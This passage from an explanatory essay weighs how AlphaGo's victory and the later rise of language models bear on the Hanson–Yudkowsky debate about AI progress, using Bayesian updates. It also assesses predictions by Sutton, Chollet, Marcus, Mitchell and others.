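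An exact simulator, easily repeated trials and a clear winner all raise the figure in the second column, because they make it likelier that a method with no wider use would still master Go. Someone who gives these features a lot of weight should choose a figure near 0.9 there, and the victory would then hardly change their belief. Hanson reasoned this way, since he expected narrow tools to succeed now and then. Yudkowsky thought the victory would have been very unlikely if Hanson were right, which puts him closer to the third row.

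A defeat at Go would have been stronger evidence than the victory. Using the figures in the first row, failure had a 10% chance if H is true and a 40% chance if H is false, so it would have cut the belief in H from 20% to about 6%. Later victories add less than the first, because once the recipe had worked at Go, success at chess was likely whether or not H was true. If its chance was 95% if H is true and 90% if H is false, success at chess would raise the belief only from 27% to about 28%. Counting each of AlphaZero's three games separately, with a ratio of 1.5, would instead raise the belief from 20% to 46%, which overstates the evidence.

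### What happened next

In 2018, Quanta Magazine reported that Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, had suggested that programs might learn to hold conversations by talking to themselves. Programs instead learned to converse from human text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word, could translate, summarise and write simple programs without separate training for each task. No program trained on games had shown nearly as wide a range of abilities.

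Reinforcement learning then greatly improved performance on tasks where a computer could check the answers. Results on the puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper show how much each stage contributed. GPT-4o, which had learned mostly from text, solved about 5% of a hidden set in 2024. That December OpenAI's o3, which had also been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, solved 76%. It had practised on the public puzzles, but the rules allowed this and people can practise on them too.

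Only some of the methods that worked in games carried over to language models. Most language models improved through trial and error without AlphaGo's tree search. DeepSeek tried a similar search while developing R1 and reported that it could not get the model to keep improving that way. One difficulty was that a sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go.

These events counted partly against both sides. Yudkowsky had summed up his side as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", yet the first broadly capable systems got their breadth from those accumulated skills. Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter, but a single network absorbed it from text, without the market in specialised components that he expected. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility when he wrote that Hanson's side might come to rely on the assumption that AI could not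 quickly absorb human culture, and he had asked people to watch for evidence against that assumption.

Language models fit Sutton's lesson in that they improved enormously with more computing, but they contradict it in that their training puts a vast amount of human knowledge into them. Sutton has since doubted that they are a clear example. *Reward is enough* was a worse guide to the order of events, because language models gained broad abilities before they were trained with rewards. Its defenders can count a correct prediction of the next word as a reward, but the hypothesis was about learning by acting and seeing the consequences, which a model does not do in pretraining.

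Among the sceptics, Marcus underestimated how much a network could learn without built-in ideas of objects and causes. Mitchell was right that AlphaGo was not a step towards everyday understanding, but within a few years machines became much better at several tasks she considered hard for them. Chollet's distinction between skill and efficiency in learning has lasted better. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that a system can now learn some new games in few actions, although they don't account for its earlier training on text.

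It is too early to settle Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded elite debaters and raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did. This counts against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, although donors gave away only part of a £1 bonus, which is hardly acting against their interests. In forecasting, the best model in the October 2025 tests still trailed the superforecasters.

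Nobody has produced a broadly capable system from reward alone. DeepMind's XLand agents came closest, but every game they learned had the same physics and controls. Ineffable Intelligence intends to build such a system without pretraining. Success would be much stronger evidence for *Reward is enough* than winning another board game.
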